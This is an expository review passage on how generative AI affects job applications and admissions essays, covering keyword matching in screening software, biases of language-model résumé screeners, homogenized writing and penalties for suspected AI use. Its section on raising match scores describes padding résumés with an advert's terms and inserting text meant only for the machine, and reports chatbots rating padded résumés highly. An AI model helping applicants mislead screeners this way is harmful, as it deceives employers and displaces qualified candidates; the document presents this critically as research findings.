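Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research, but their evidence could also mean that reviewers mark down papers that sound machine-written. More complex language may mean that AI wrote more of the text, and publication would then partly reflect reviewers' dislike of the style. The study also can't show that AI caused the reversal, since researchers chose whether to use it.

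Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 papers in health informatics and found no consistent difference in citations between AI-assisted papers and others from the same period. They caution that citations measure recognition, not quality. The finding is consistent with the reversal, because AI-assisted papers could be just as good on average even if their prose is a weaker guide to which ones are good.

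Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may now rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. They also found that AI increased output most among researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language. If editors do rely more on status, some of the researchers who wrote more papers with AI's help may find it harder to publish them.

### From one-off coding jobs to salaried ones

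Freelancer.com is an extreme case. Employers there choose among dozens of strangers for a job worth about $110, and most applicants took less than two minutes to produce a cover letter. An employer filling a salaried job usually also has a résumé, references and at least one interview, so she loses less if cover letters become uninformative.

In other ways, the loss could be greater outside freelancing. Freelancers have public ratings from past clients, which employers can use when proposals no longer help them choose. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time jobseekers and university applicants have nothing comparable. Freelance clients can also try someone out cheaply, and Galdin suggests hiring a person for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. That is difficult when the candidate would have to leave another job first.

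Pay also works differently in salaried jobs. In the simulation, employers lose little because less able freelancers charge less. Many salaried jobs have a fixed salary or a narrow range, so an employer who picks the wrong person may pay them just as much as the right one. The 1% fall in total surplus therefore isn't even a rough guide to the effect on salaried hiring.

Galdin and Silbert also expect the effect to depend on how hard applicants must compete. When jobs are scarce, everyone has a reason to make every application look perfect, whether or not the job suits them. Applicants gain more from saying which kinds of work they want when jobs are easier to find, and AI can help them say it clearly. A salaried applicant has more reason to be honest about her preferences than a freelancer bidding for a week's work, because she may be in the job for years.

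## Matching the keywords that screening software looks for

An employer may use an applicant tracking system (ATS) to sort applications by how well each résumé matches the job. Suppose a posting attracts 400 applications and the recruiter has time to read only the top 40. If the software ranks a good engineer 200th, the recruiter never sees her résumé. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that screening software influences who gets attention even if recruiters make every formal decision. Applicants therefore have a reason to write for the software as well as the recruiter, and some AI coaches offer to help them.

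### What an ATS does

An ATS first parses each résumé into fields such as employers, dates and skills. Recruiters can then search the resulting profiles for a word such as "Python". Many employers also ask knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a required licence or may legally work in the country, and a wrong answer can end the application. Some systems also rank applicants by a match score.

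Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Over 90% of the employers used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates at the start of hiring.

Parsing also used to cause problems. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) warned that software often garbled PDFs and could miss an applicant's work history if it was under an unusual heading. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that recruiters now find such errors rare and open the original file when one occurs.

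### The claim that software rejects most résumés

Gioino (2026), in *‘AI killed the cover letter.’*, claims without a source that no human ever sees three quarters of résumés. Fortune said in 2014 that the figure probably came from Preptel, a company that sold job-search services. *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth*, a post on the careers blog The Interview Guys, traces it to a 2012 Preptel sales pitch and says that no credible research supports it.

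The usual rebuttal also comes from a company with a commercial interest, Enhancv, which makes a résumé-writing tool. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reports that Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters. According to GeekWire, 92% of them said their ATS didn't automatically reject résumés for formatting, content or design. The other two recruiters used automatic rejection for things like a missing licence, the wrong location or a very low match score.

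Twenty-five recruiters are too few for a reliable percentage, and the share of recruiters who use automatic rejection doesn't tell us what share of résumés go unread. The University of Kentucky's *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024) argues that applicants can fairly say an ATS rejected them once it ranks them. In the example above, the software rejected nobody, but no human read 360 of the résumés. The 75% figure has no known basis, but a low ranking can still keep someone from getting a job.

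In Fuller and colleagues' survey, 88% of employers said that the hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% said so for mid-skilled candidates. These figures reflect executives' opinions and don't measure how many qualified candidates are screened out.

Employers choose the criteria, and ERE, a recruiting trade site, objected to headlines that blamed the software. Criteria that each look reasonable can together exclude many people. Fuller told WorkingNation that filters add up until people who are 80% or 90% qualified drop out without any human assessing them. Suppose an employer applies five filters, and each wrongly excludes a random 10% of the qualified people who reach it. Only 59% of qualified people (0.9⁵) would get through all five.

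### How a match score works

Companies that sell these systems rarely publish their formulas, but a standard textbook method shows the principle. It gives each word in a document a weight called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

weight = times the word appears in the document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

The second part gives rare words more weight. If 900 of 1,000 job adverts contain "team" and 10 contain "Kubernetes" (a tool for running software on many computers), one mention of "Kubernetes" weighs about 44 times as much as one mention of "team".

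The software then compares the advert's weights with the résumé's, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of (weight in advert × weight in résumé) ÷ (length of advert × length of résumé)

The sum is over all words, and a document's "length" is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result ranges from 0, when the documents share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

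Suppose that every word has a weight of 1. An advert asks for Python, SQL, forecasting and dashboards, and an analyst's résumé lists Python, SQL, statistics and teaching. The advert and the résumé share two words, and each has a length of √4 = 2, so their similarity is 2 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.50. If the analyst adds "forecasting" and "dashboards" without having learned anything new, the two share four words and the résumé's length becomes √6, so the similarity rises to 4 ÷ (2 × √6), or about 0.82.

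Adding fashionable words at random doesn't work as well. If the analyst adds ten more terms that aren't in the advert, the résumé's length rises to √16 = 4 and the similarity falls back to 0.50. To raise the score, the analyst needs words from this particular advert, and a chatbot can pick them out in seconds.

Newer systems compare meanings. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then apply the same cosine formula to the embeddings. In *The Algorithmic Barrier*, Fofanah (2026) gives the example of "statistical modeling with Python" and "machine learning using scikit-learn", which can match without sharing a keyword.

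### Three ways to raise the score

The analyst might have done forecasting for years but called it "demand planning". Replacing her term with the employer's raises her score without changing her ability, but it makes the screening more accurate, just as correcting an able engineer's grammar does. Recruiters seem to welcome this, since ClearanceJobs reports that they want natural phrasing that echoes the job description, without keyword stuffing.

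But if she has never made a forecast, adding the word has the same effect on the score and misleads the employer. She may be found out if the recruiter asks about forecasting at the interview, but by then she has taken an interview slot from someone else. The formula can't tell these two cases apart, and neither can an AI coach that sees only the résumé and the advert, so the coach has to ask her whether she has done any forecasting.

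A third tactic, inserting text meant only for the machine, is plain deception, because it contains no information about the applicant.

Whether padding works depends on the software. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave free versions of popular chatbots two versions of a résumé for a finance job. Neither showed relevant experience, but one had added finance terms. Grok's fast mode rated the plain version 15 out of 100 and the padded one 92. Le Chat's slow mode rated them 10 and 89.5. The fast modes of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both versions low ratings, and ChatGPT described the padded one as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience. These were general chatbots, not commercial hiring systems, but some recruiters may use them in the same way.

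### When matching the advert's words helps the employer

Honest keyword matching is easiest to defend when the filter is crude. Fofanah simulated screening with 1,000 invented pairs of candidates and jobs. Half of the candidates were qualified, meaning they had at least 80% of the required skills. The simulation described each candidate's skills in varied wording, including synonyms and acronyms. A keyword filter passed anyone whose résumé contained at least 40% of the required terms, and a second filter used embeddings. The table's counts of unqualified candidates are calculated from the published precision figures.

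| | Keyword filter | Matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates passed (of 500) | 261 | 449 |
| Qualified candidates rejected | 239 | 51 |
| Unqualified candidates passed (of 500) | About 30 | About 290 |

The keyword filter rejected nearly half of the qualified candidates only because of their wording. Matching by meaning accepted most of those candidates but also accepted more than half of the unqualified ones.

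When candidates mostly used standard terms, the keyword filter scored 0.92 on a combined measure of both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, and matching by meaning scored 0.73. With the most varied wording, the keyword filter scored 0.28 and matching by meaning scored 0.69. A coach that helped every qualified applicant describe her real skills in the employer's words would therefore make even a crude filter work well. But nobody in the simulation claimed skills they lacked. If unqualified applicants also copy the advert's terms, the filter passes everyone.

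Fofanah deliberately built the varied wording into the data, so the simulation shows how a filter can fail, not how often real filters do.

The keywords may also have been of little use to employers in the first place. In *Decision Traces*, Shafiq (2026) examined 10,765 insurance agents hired by a large US company. None of the 3,597 résumé keywords tested was a statistically significant predictor that an agent would reach the company's sales threshold. Agents with insurance experience reached it less often (28.0%) than those without (33.7%).

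This evidence is weaker than it looks. Shafiq works for a company that sells a rival way of scoring candidates. Some keywords appeared on as few as five profiles, and a test strict enough to account for 3,597 comparisons will miss modest effects. The data also cover only people who got the job. As with the Freelancer.com ratings, this can make a useful quality look useless or even harmful.

### Language models as screeners

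Employers can also ask a large language model to judge the whole résumé. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, compared this approach with TF-IDF, a keyword-weighting method, using 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. TF-IDF gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 48% of pairs, with ties counted as failures. Small language models did so in 55% to 78% of pairs.

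The language models were less consistent, however. When the researchers presented the same facts in a résumé differently, for instance by having AI polish the prose, 29% to 46% of the models' comparisons changed outcome. Some of these comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in score can change the outcome. The figure for TF-IDF was 5%, largely because the rewritten résumés kept the phrases it matches.

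Larger models are better at identifying the stronger candidate. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Real applicants are harder to compare because each usually has a qualification the other lacks.

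The order of the résumés can matter too. Roy and colleagues tested four more recent models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can avoid this problem by having the model score each résumé separately. But the scores need checking too, because a score of 60 corresponded to a recommendation to shortlist from one model and a rejection from another.

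### Whether language models favour their own writing

An applicant might gain by using the same language model as the employer. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had language models write new ones from the rest. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job advert.

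Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the five larger models still picked their own summaries more often than the human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that a model picked its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%.

The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models checked this way consistently chose their own summaries even when people thought the human version was better. The preference also remained when the models had only revised the human summary.

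This doesn't show that models favour *their own* writing, because a model that favoured all AI-written prose would give the same result. Comparisons between AI models test this better, but the results were mixed. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of two other models by 12% and 15.5%. Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using AI at all, and much less from using the same model as the employer.

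Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each pool, human-written and AI-written versions of five candidates' résumés competed for four places. The versions written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, and the gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

They tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the second, they had two very small models vote alongside it.

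| Preference for its own summary | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Told to ignore who wrote it | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Two small models also vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Voting worked better, but it may have made the choices more random. One of the small models, Llama-3.2-3B, identified the stronger candidate in only 55% of Chen and Xiao's pairs. An employer would need to check that voting both reduces the preference and still picks good candidates.

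Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) later extended this work to newer models and cover letters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They had 11 models write letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models score them from 1 to 10. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it isn't a replication. When the evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, the largest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, the evaluators scored the CVs of well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher on average than those of moderately matched ones.

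Such small differences still changed some outcomes. In the worst case, all the stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 more of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half than if everyone had used the same model.

Together, these results suggest that applicants who write without AI while others use it have the most to lose. If everyone used AI, only the smaller differences between models would remain.

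Pagan and colleagues also found that when evaluators saw only the letter, its score depended most on how close it was in meaning to the job advert. This mattered nearly three times as much as readability, the next most important feature. Employers on Freelancer.com came to value tailoring less after AI made it easy, but an employer who leaves screening to a language model may keep rewarding it.

### Whether résumé-optimizing tools lead to interviews

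Companies that sell résumé-optimizing tools advertise large gains, but no sound study seems to have measured whether matching keywords leads to more interviews or job offers. Research on the tools tends to judge them by match scores instead. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes a tool that searches a person's old résumés for relevant experience and marks which edits are supported by them. Searching the old résumés raised an ATS-style score by an average of 7.8 points for six jobs similar to the candidate's past work, and lowered it by 8.0 points for two jobs that needed expertise the candidate lacked. One would hope for this pattern from an honest tool, but eight job descriptions are very few, and a higher match score doesn't necessarily lead to an interview.

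Wiles and colleagues ran the field experiment that comes closest to testing keyword matching, but their writing tool corrected language and didn't match profiles to job adverts. Cui and colleagues found that AI-tailored letters got more callbacks on Freelancer.com, but the site's ranking ignored the text, so the extra callbacks depended on human readers.

A proper test would give a keyword tool to a random half of applicants for salaried jobs and compare the two halves' interviews and offers. It would also need to measure how well the additional interviewees did in the interview and on the job, because interviews could increase whether the tool helped qualified applicants get past the screening software or helped unqualified ones pad their résumés.

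## How AI help makes different applicants sound alike

Applicants who rewrite their résumés in an advert's words also make them more like one another's. AI help with letters and essays can have this effect even when there is no advert to copy. In LeadDev's *Cover letters used to mean something* (2025), the recruiter David Berwick describes the letters he now gets: "Same wording, same structure, same 'I am excited to apply' tone." He used to read cover letters for a sense of the candidate's personality, but now rarely reads them unless the CV already stands out.

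Researchers call this growing similarity between different people's texts homogenization. It differs from compression, which concerns quality, and either can happen without the other.

### Similar content and similar quality

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for a master's degree in public health. Ana writes about her job in a clinic, and a reader grades her essay 8 out of 10. Ben writes about caring for his father and gets a 4. We can compare the content by scoring each essay on how much it is about work and how much it is about family, then applying the cosine formula that screening software uses for match scores.

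| | Grades (Ana, Ben) | Ana's content (work, family) | Ben's content (work, family) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| AI corrects each essay | 8 and 7 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| AI suggests what to write about | 8 and 4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the grades are closer together, but the reader still learns that one applicant worked in a clinic and the other nursed a parent. In the third row, a chatbot has advised both to write about how work and family taught them compassion. The reader can still see that Ana writes better, but learns less about how the applicants' lives differ. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made pitches more alike in rated quality, but that result doesn't show whether their content converged.

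*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from fiction, a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the tool, even though readers got a narrower range of stories. Applicants also have a good reason to use AI, even though gatekeepers get a narrower range of applications.

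*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect, which was stronger when the task limited what people could sensibly come up with. Writing a cover letter for a particular job is a fairly limiting task, so the effect there may be larger than average.

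### Two ways to measure similarity

Most studies compare texts by their embeddings, as newer screening software does, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average depends on the embedding model and the topic, so two essays about favourite foods will score as fairly similar no matter who wrote them. A similarity of 0.54 therefore means little by itself, and scores can be compared reliably only within one study.

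Another approach is to add essays to a pool one at a time and count the new ideas in each one. If the first essay is about debating and a grandmother, and the second is about debating and robotics, the second adds one new idea.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose 1,000 applicants use ten very different templates, with 100 applicants copying each one. About nine in ten pairs of applications come from different templates, so the average similarity is low. But a reader who has seen all ten templates will find nothing new in the remaining applications.

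### Admissions essays by people and by GPT-4

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev used 2,200 college admissions essays to measure how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a pool. Human essays added more than GPT-4 essays, and the gap widened as the pool grew. So the loss of variety should be worse for a university with 50,000 applicants than for an employer with 20.

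This comparison is between essays written wholly by people and wholly by a model. Many applicants use a model for only part of the work, and *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, a 2026 study of student essays, criticises earlier research for leaving them out.

A larger study by some of the same researchers comes closer to what applicants do. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, both within each essay and between essays. Readers still judged the later essays more creative because of their varied vocabulary. They did so even when they considered many essays together, so admissions officers may not notice that the ideas have become more alike.

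A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. In 2023 the US Supreme Court banned race-based admissions but made an exception for essays that describe racial hardship, as Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*. That exception gave many minority applicants a new reason to write about the same subject, and the trend Moon and colleagues found was strongest among minority applicants.

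In controlled experiments reported by the newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both uses made the words more varied and the ideas less varied, but the revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones. This fits the difference between editing and generating, since a revised essay still starts from something the applicant chose to tell.

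### Rich and poor applicants' essays

Lee and colleagues studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They compared applicants whose application fee was waived because of financial need with other applicants. In 2020, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and simpler sentences on average. By 2024, the two groups' essays looked much the same on these measures.

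ChatGPT can't have started this convergence, because the gap was already shrinking before its release. Lee and colleagues suggest paid coaching and standardized preparation as other possible causes. But the convergence sped up in 2024, the first full admissions cycle with ChatGPT. Using a detector, they estimated that AI wrote about 10% of that year's text from applicants with fee waivers and 8% from the rest. The same method gave estimates of 3% to 5% in earlier years, when there was almost no AI text to find, so the real increase was probably closer to 5 points.

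Two groups can also have the same average while their members vary as much as ever. Lee and colleagues show that rich and poor applicants' essays became harder to tell apart, but not that individual essays became more alike. Among applicants whose essays showed some sign of AI, those with fee waivers still had a less varied vocabulary, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although their words were just as long.

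### Whose style AI essays resemble

If AI makes essays more alike, it matters which applicants' writing they come to resemble. Alvero and colleagues used essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California, written between 2015 and 2017. They counted types of words, such as pronouns and articles, and trained software to predict each applicant's background from the counts. They then generated 101,076 essays by giving four AI models the same essay questions, and used the software to predict an author's background for each one.

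| | Actual applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a parent with a degree | 51% | 90% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| Attended a private school | 14% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 84% |
| Has above-median school grades | 50% | 14% | 50% | 7% | 39% |

The software classed most AI essays as the work of privately educated children of graduates. But it also gave three of the four models below-average grades, which would be surprising if the models simply wrote like privileged, successful students. More likely, AI essays don't closely resemble those of any real group. The software could only label an essay "public" or "private", even if the essay was unlike anything it was trained on, and Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't very accurate on human essays either. The table is good evidence that the models' default style is socially slanted, but the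 percentages don't reliably measure how slanted it is.

The models were small or are now old, and the instructions contained only the essay question. Alvero and colleagues cite another study that also gave models details such as the applicant's gender, ethnicity and parents' education, and found that this made no difference. That isn't very surprising, because the fact that an applicant's parents left school at 16 doesn't give a model any events from her own life.

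### How suggestions changed Indian writers' English

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested what happens when AI only makes suggestions as people write. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random 65 of the 118 saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

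Pieces by an Indian and an American on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Pieces also became more alike within each country, but by less (0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the US).

To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared writers in one country who had suggestions with writers in the other who didn't. Suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. The Indians also relied on the suggestions more, which may explain some of the difference. The study's significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, though they come from only 118 people, so these small effects are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

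AI suggestions made Indian and American writers harder to tell apart even in emails, which gave them little reason to mention anything Indian or American. Software trained to guess the writer's country was right for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the second group. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

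In the other pieces, the writers' choice of detail changed too. One Indian who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, with AI, accurately described lamps, fireworks, family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", but left out the religious side of the festival. Agarwal and colleagues found the same contrast in other essays about Diwali. The first festival the tool suggested was always Christmas.

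### Whether newer models, better prompts or personal details help

Newer models don't seem to solve the problem by themselves. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had models write fiction and found that, with a basic prompt, newer ones were not notably better than older ones. One reason may be that training a model to give answers people like also narrows the range of answers it gives. Today's chatbots are all trained this way. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, which wasn't.

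Switching to another chatbot may not make an applicant sound much more distinctive. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to people and to many language models. Different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did.

Attempts to make AI writing more varied by changing the prompt have had mixed results. Moon, Green and Kushlev changed both the prompts and the model's settings, but human essays still added more new ideas. In the fiction study, a long prompt with an invented author's biography and advice on genre, quality and planning lowered the average similarity between stories from 0.68 to 0.58. The researchers didn't test each part of the prompt separately, but stories based on the same biography had a similarity of 0.71, so differences between the biographies probably caused much of the drop. This is encouraging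 for an applicant who gives a chatbot a detailed account of her own life, but it also suggests that applicants who supply the same few facts will get similar essays.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also reports that uniformity depends on the prompt. In 6,875 essays, AI improved quality but made the structure more uniform, though a differently designed prompt could make the structure more varied instead.

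A tool can also imitate the applicant's own writing. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a model given a sample of someone's creative writing suggested more metaphors, while one without a sample used generic words such as "leverage". These are a few examples rather than a measured effect, and they concern style more than content.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a more mechanical remedy. Its tool has a model answer the same prompt 12 times, averages the embeddings of those answers to find the model's typical answer, and steers the draft away from that point by an amount the user chooses. This should make the draft more unusual, but a draft can be unusual in many ways, and the tool can't determine which of them would be true of the applicant.

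An evaluator needs differences between essays to reflect differences between applicants. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that the variety researchers add to model output through prompts and training may be superficial, with no basis in the experiences that make people's writing differ. For example, an invented childhood would make an essay distinctive without telling the evaluator anything about the applicant.

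### What an evaluator loses

Some of the lost variation was only a distraction. An employer has no good use for signs of an applicant's nationality in an email about leave, and an applicant who would have faced prejudice is better off without them. A recruiter may also find it easier to compare the facts if every letter has the same layout and tone.

But style also carried information. Before ChatGPT, software could use the topics and words in University of California applicants' essays to explain about half of the variation in their SAT scores. Alvero and colleagues also cite a study in which similar word counts predicted enrolled students' final grades. A university that sees test scores and school grades already has most of this information. One that has stopped asking for test scores may have been getting some of it from essays, perhaps without its readers realizing. If essays converged,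 it would lose that information, but also a source of bias, because essay style is closely linked to family income.

Evidence of motivation and fit is harder to replace. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) write in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that essays have traditionally provided this evidence beyond what grades and test scores show. For *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, readers looked for seven personal qualities, including leadership and a wish to help others, in 3,131 applicants' essays about their activities and jobs. Such qualities predict success at college, but readers can only find them if the essay describes what the applicant did. The essays about Diwali suggest that these details can be lost even when the writer chooses which suggestions to accept.

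A similarity score can't show whether applications have lost the details that help recruiters tell applicants apart. Two letters might share nine paragraphs out of ten and differ only in the one that explains why each person wants the job. Software would rate them nearly identical, but the recruiter would have lost very little information. None of these homogenization studies checked whether essays now predict applicants' later performance less well. The closest evidence is from Freelancer.com, where proposals that looked well tailored stopped predicting good work, but Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring, not similarity.

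Application essays also resembled one another before chatbots. To Vima describes a "template economy" in admissions that already rewarded stories of adversity, resilience and growth, and Lee and colleagues point out that rich families have long paid consultants to shape such stories. A chatbot offers much the same template to everyone, so a polished story of resilience is now weaker evidence that the applicant's parents could afford a consultant.

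Still, consultants probably never made essays as uniform as chatbots can. Some of the human essays in the comparison with GPT-4 presumably had a consultant's help, yet the human essays as a group contained more ideas than GPT-4's. Each consultant works with a limited number of applicants and has her own habits, whereas millions of people use a few chatbots that tend to give similar answers.

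## How evaluators respond to AI-written applications

Evaluators who notice that applications have begun to sound alike can try to identify the ones AI wrote and mark those down. They can also give all written material less weight and assess applicants in some other way, which doesn't require them to detect AI writing. Cui and colleagues found that after Freelancer.com launched its writing tool, even employers with no earlier hire on the site to compare with discounted tailored letters. Marking down suspected AI writing targets particular applicants, so its effects depend on how often evaluators suspect the right ones.

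### A master's programme that banned AI

The most detailed evidence on suspicion comes from Isley and colleagues, who studied 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words, and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023 the statement also covered generative AI.

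In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. The real shares are probably higher, because these figures leave out essays in which AI wrote only part of the text. Younger applicants used AI more, but applicants with low test scores didn't use it noticeably more than those with high scores. AI use is therefore a weak indicator of academic ability in this pool.

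To measure quality, the researchers had a language model grade every essay on seven criteria. They weighted the criteria using ratings from five of the programme's admissions officers, who each rated up to 100 essays. The combined grades correlated at .70 with the officers' average ratings.

After ChatGPT's release, grades for grammar, style and clarity rose sharply, and by 2025 the increase was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Grades for answering the question, voice, commitment to public service and leadership rose less, and some had begun to rise before the release. AI seems to have improved the prose of these essays much more than their content.

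### The admissions penalty

In 2023 and 2024 the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than other applicants. Isley and colleagues estimated how much each additional AI-written essay changed an applicant's chance of admission, then adjusted for several hundred facts about the applicant, such as grades, test scores, work history and the strength of recommendation letters. People who used AI submitted 2.32 AI-written essays on average, and the last column of the table uses this average.

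| What the comparison adjusts for | Change per AI essay (percentage points) | Change for the average AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.7 | −17.9 |
| The applicant's record | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| The applicant's record and the quality of the essays | −2.6 | −6.0 |

Most of the unadjusted gap disappears among applicants with similar records. Adjusting for essay quality makes the estimate larger again, because AI also improved the essays, and better essays help applicants. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that each AI essay lost 2.6 points for seeming AI-written and gained 1.1 for being well written.

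The 2.6 figure is less reliable than the 1.5 figure. Suppose two essays are equally good, but only one writer had help from AI. That writer would presumably have written a worse essay alone, so she may also be a weaker applicant in ways that the adjustments miss. The estimate would then count some of that weakness as a penalty for using AI. The 1.5 figure avoids this problem, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, and other unrecorded differences between the two groups could still explain it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that AI essays brought these applicants no net advantage, despite the better writing.

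### How well admissions officers recognise AI writing

The admissions office didn't run essays through a detector and had no system for penalising AI use, so if officers did penalise it, they must have recognised it by reading. Isley and colleagues tested whether the five officers could do this by giving them 100 past essays from applicants with similar records. GPTZero had classed half of the essays as AI-written. The officers rated each essay from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI").

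The officers' suspicion ratings had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen AI essay would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen human essay about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50% and perfect judgement 100%. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating, so the others probably did somewhat better than 0.70.

The officers, with an AUC of 0.70, did much better than the recruiters in the second Dutch experiment, who did no better than chance. The officers had the advantage of knowing the programme and having read many answers to the same questions. But an AUC of 0.70 still allows many mistakes. Of the essays that officers rated as more likely AI than human, GPTZero classed about a third as human.

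Even that figure depends on half the essays being AI-written. The published results imply that officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. At those rates, a larger share of their suspicions would be wrong if fewer applicants used AI. In a pool of 100 essays where AI wrote only 20, they would suspect about 14 AI essays and 27 human ones, so about two thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

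The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. Among essays with similar machine grades, each step up the suspicion scale went with a mark about 0.11 points lower on a six-point scale. Whether GPTZero had flagged the essay made no clear difference. An applicant wrongly suspected of using AI may therefore be marked down as much as one who used it. But each officer gave both ratings after reading the essay, so officers may also have suspected AI because they already thought the essay was weak.

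The pattern extends beyond admissions. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed 940 American adults press releases by invented freelancers and asked whether AI had written them. Participants who were sure a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 75 out of 100, compared with around 40 among those who were sure AI had written it. The drop was similar whatever the freelancer's apparent gender, race or nationality. But the participants weren't recruiters, and being asked about AI gave them reason to be suspicious.

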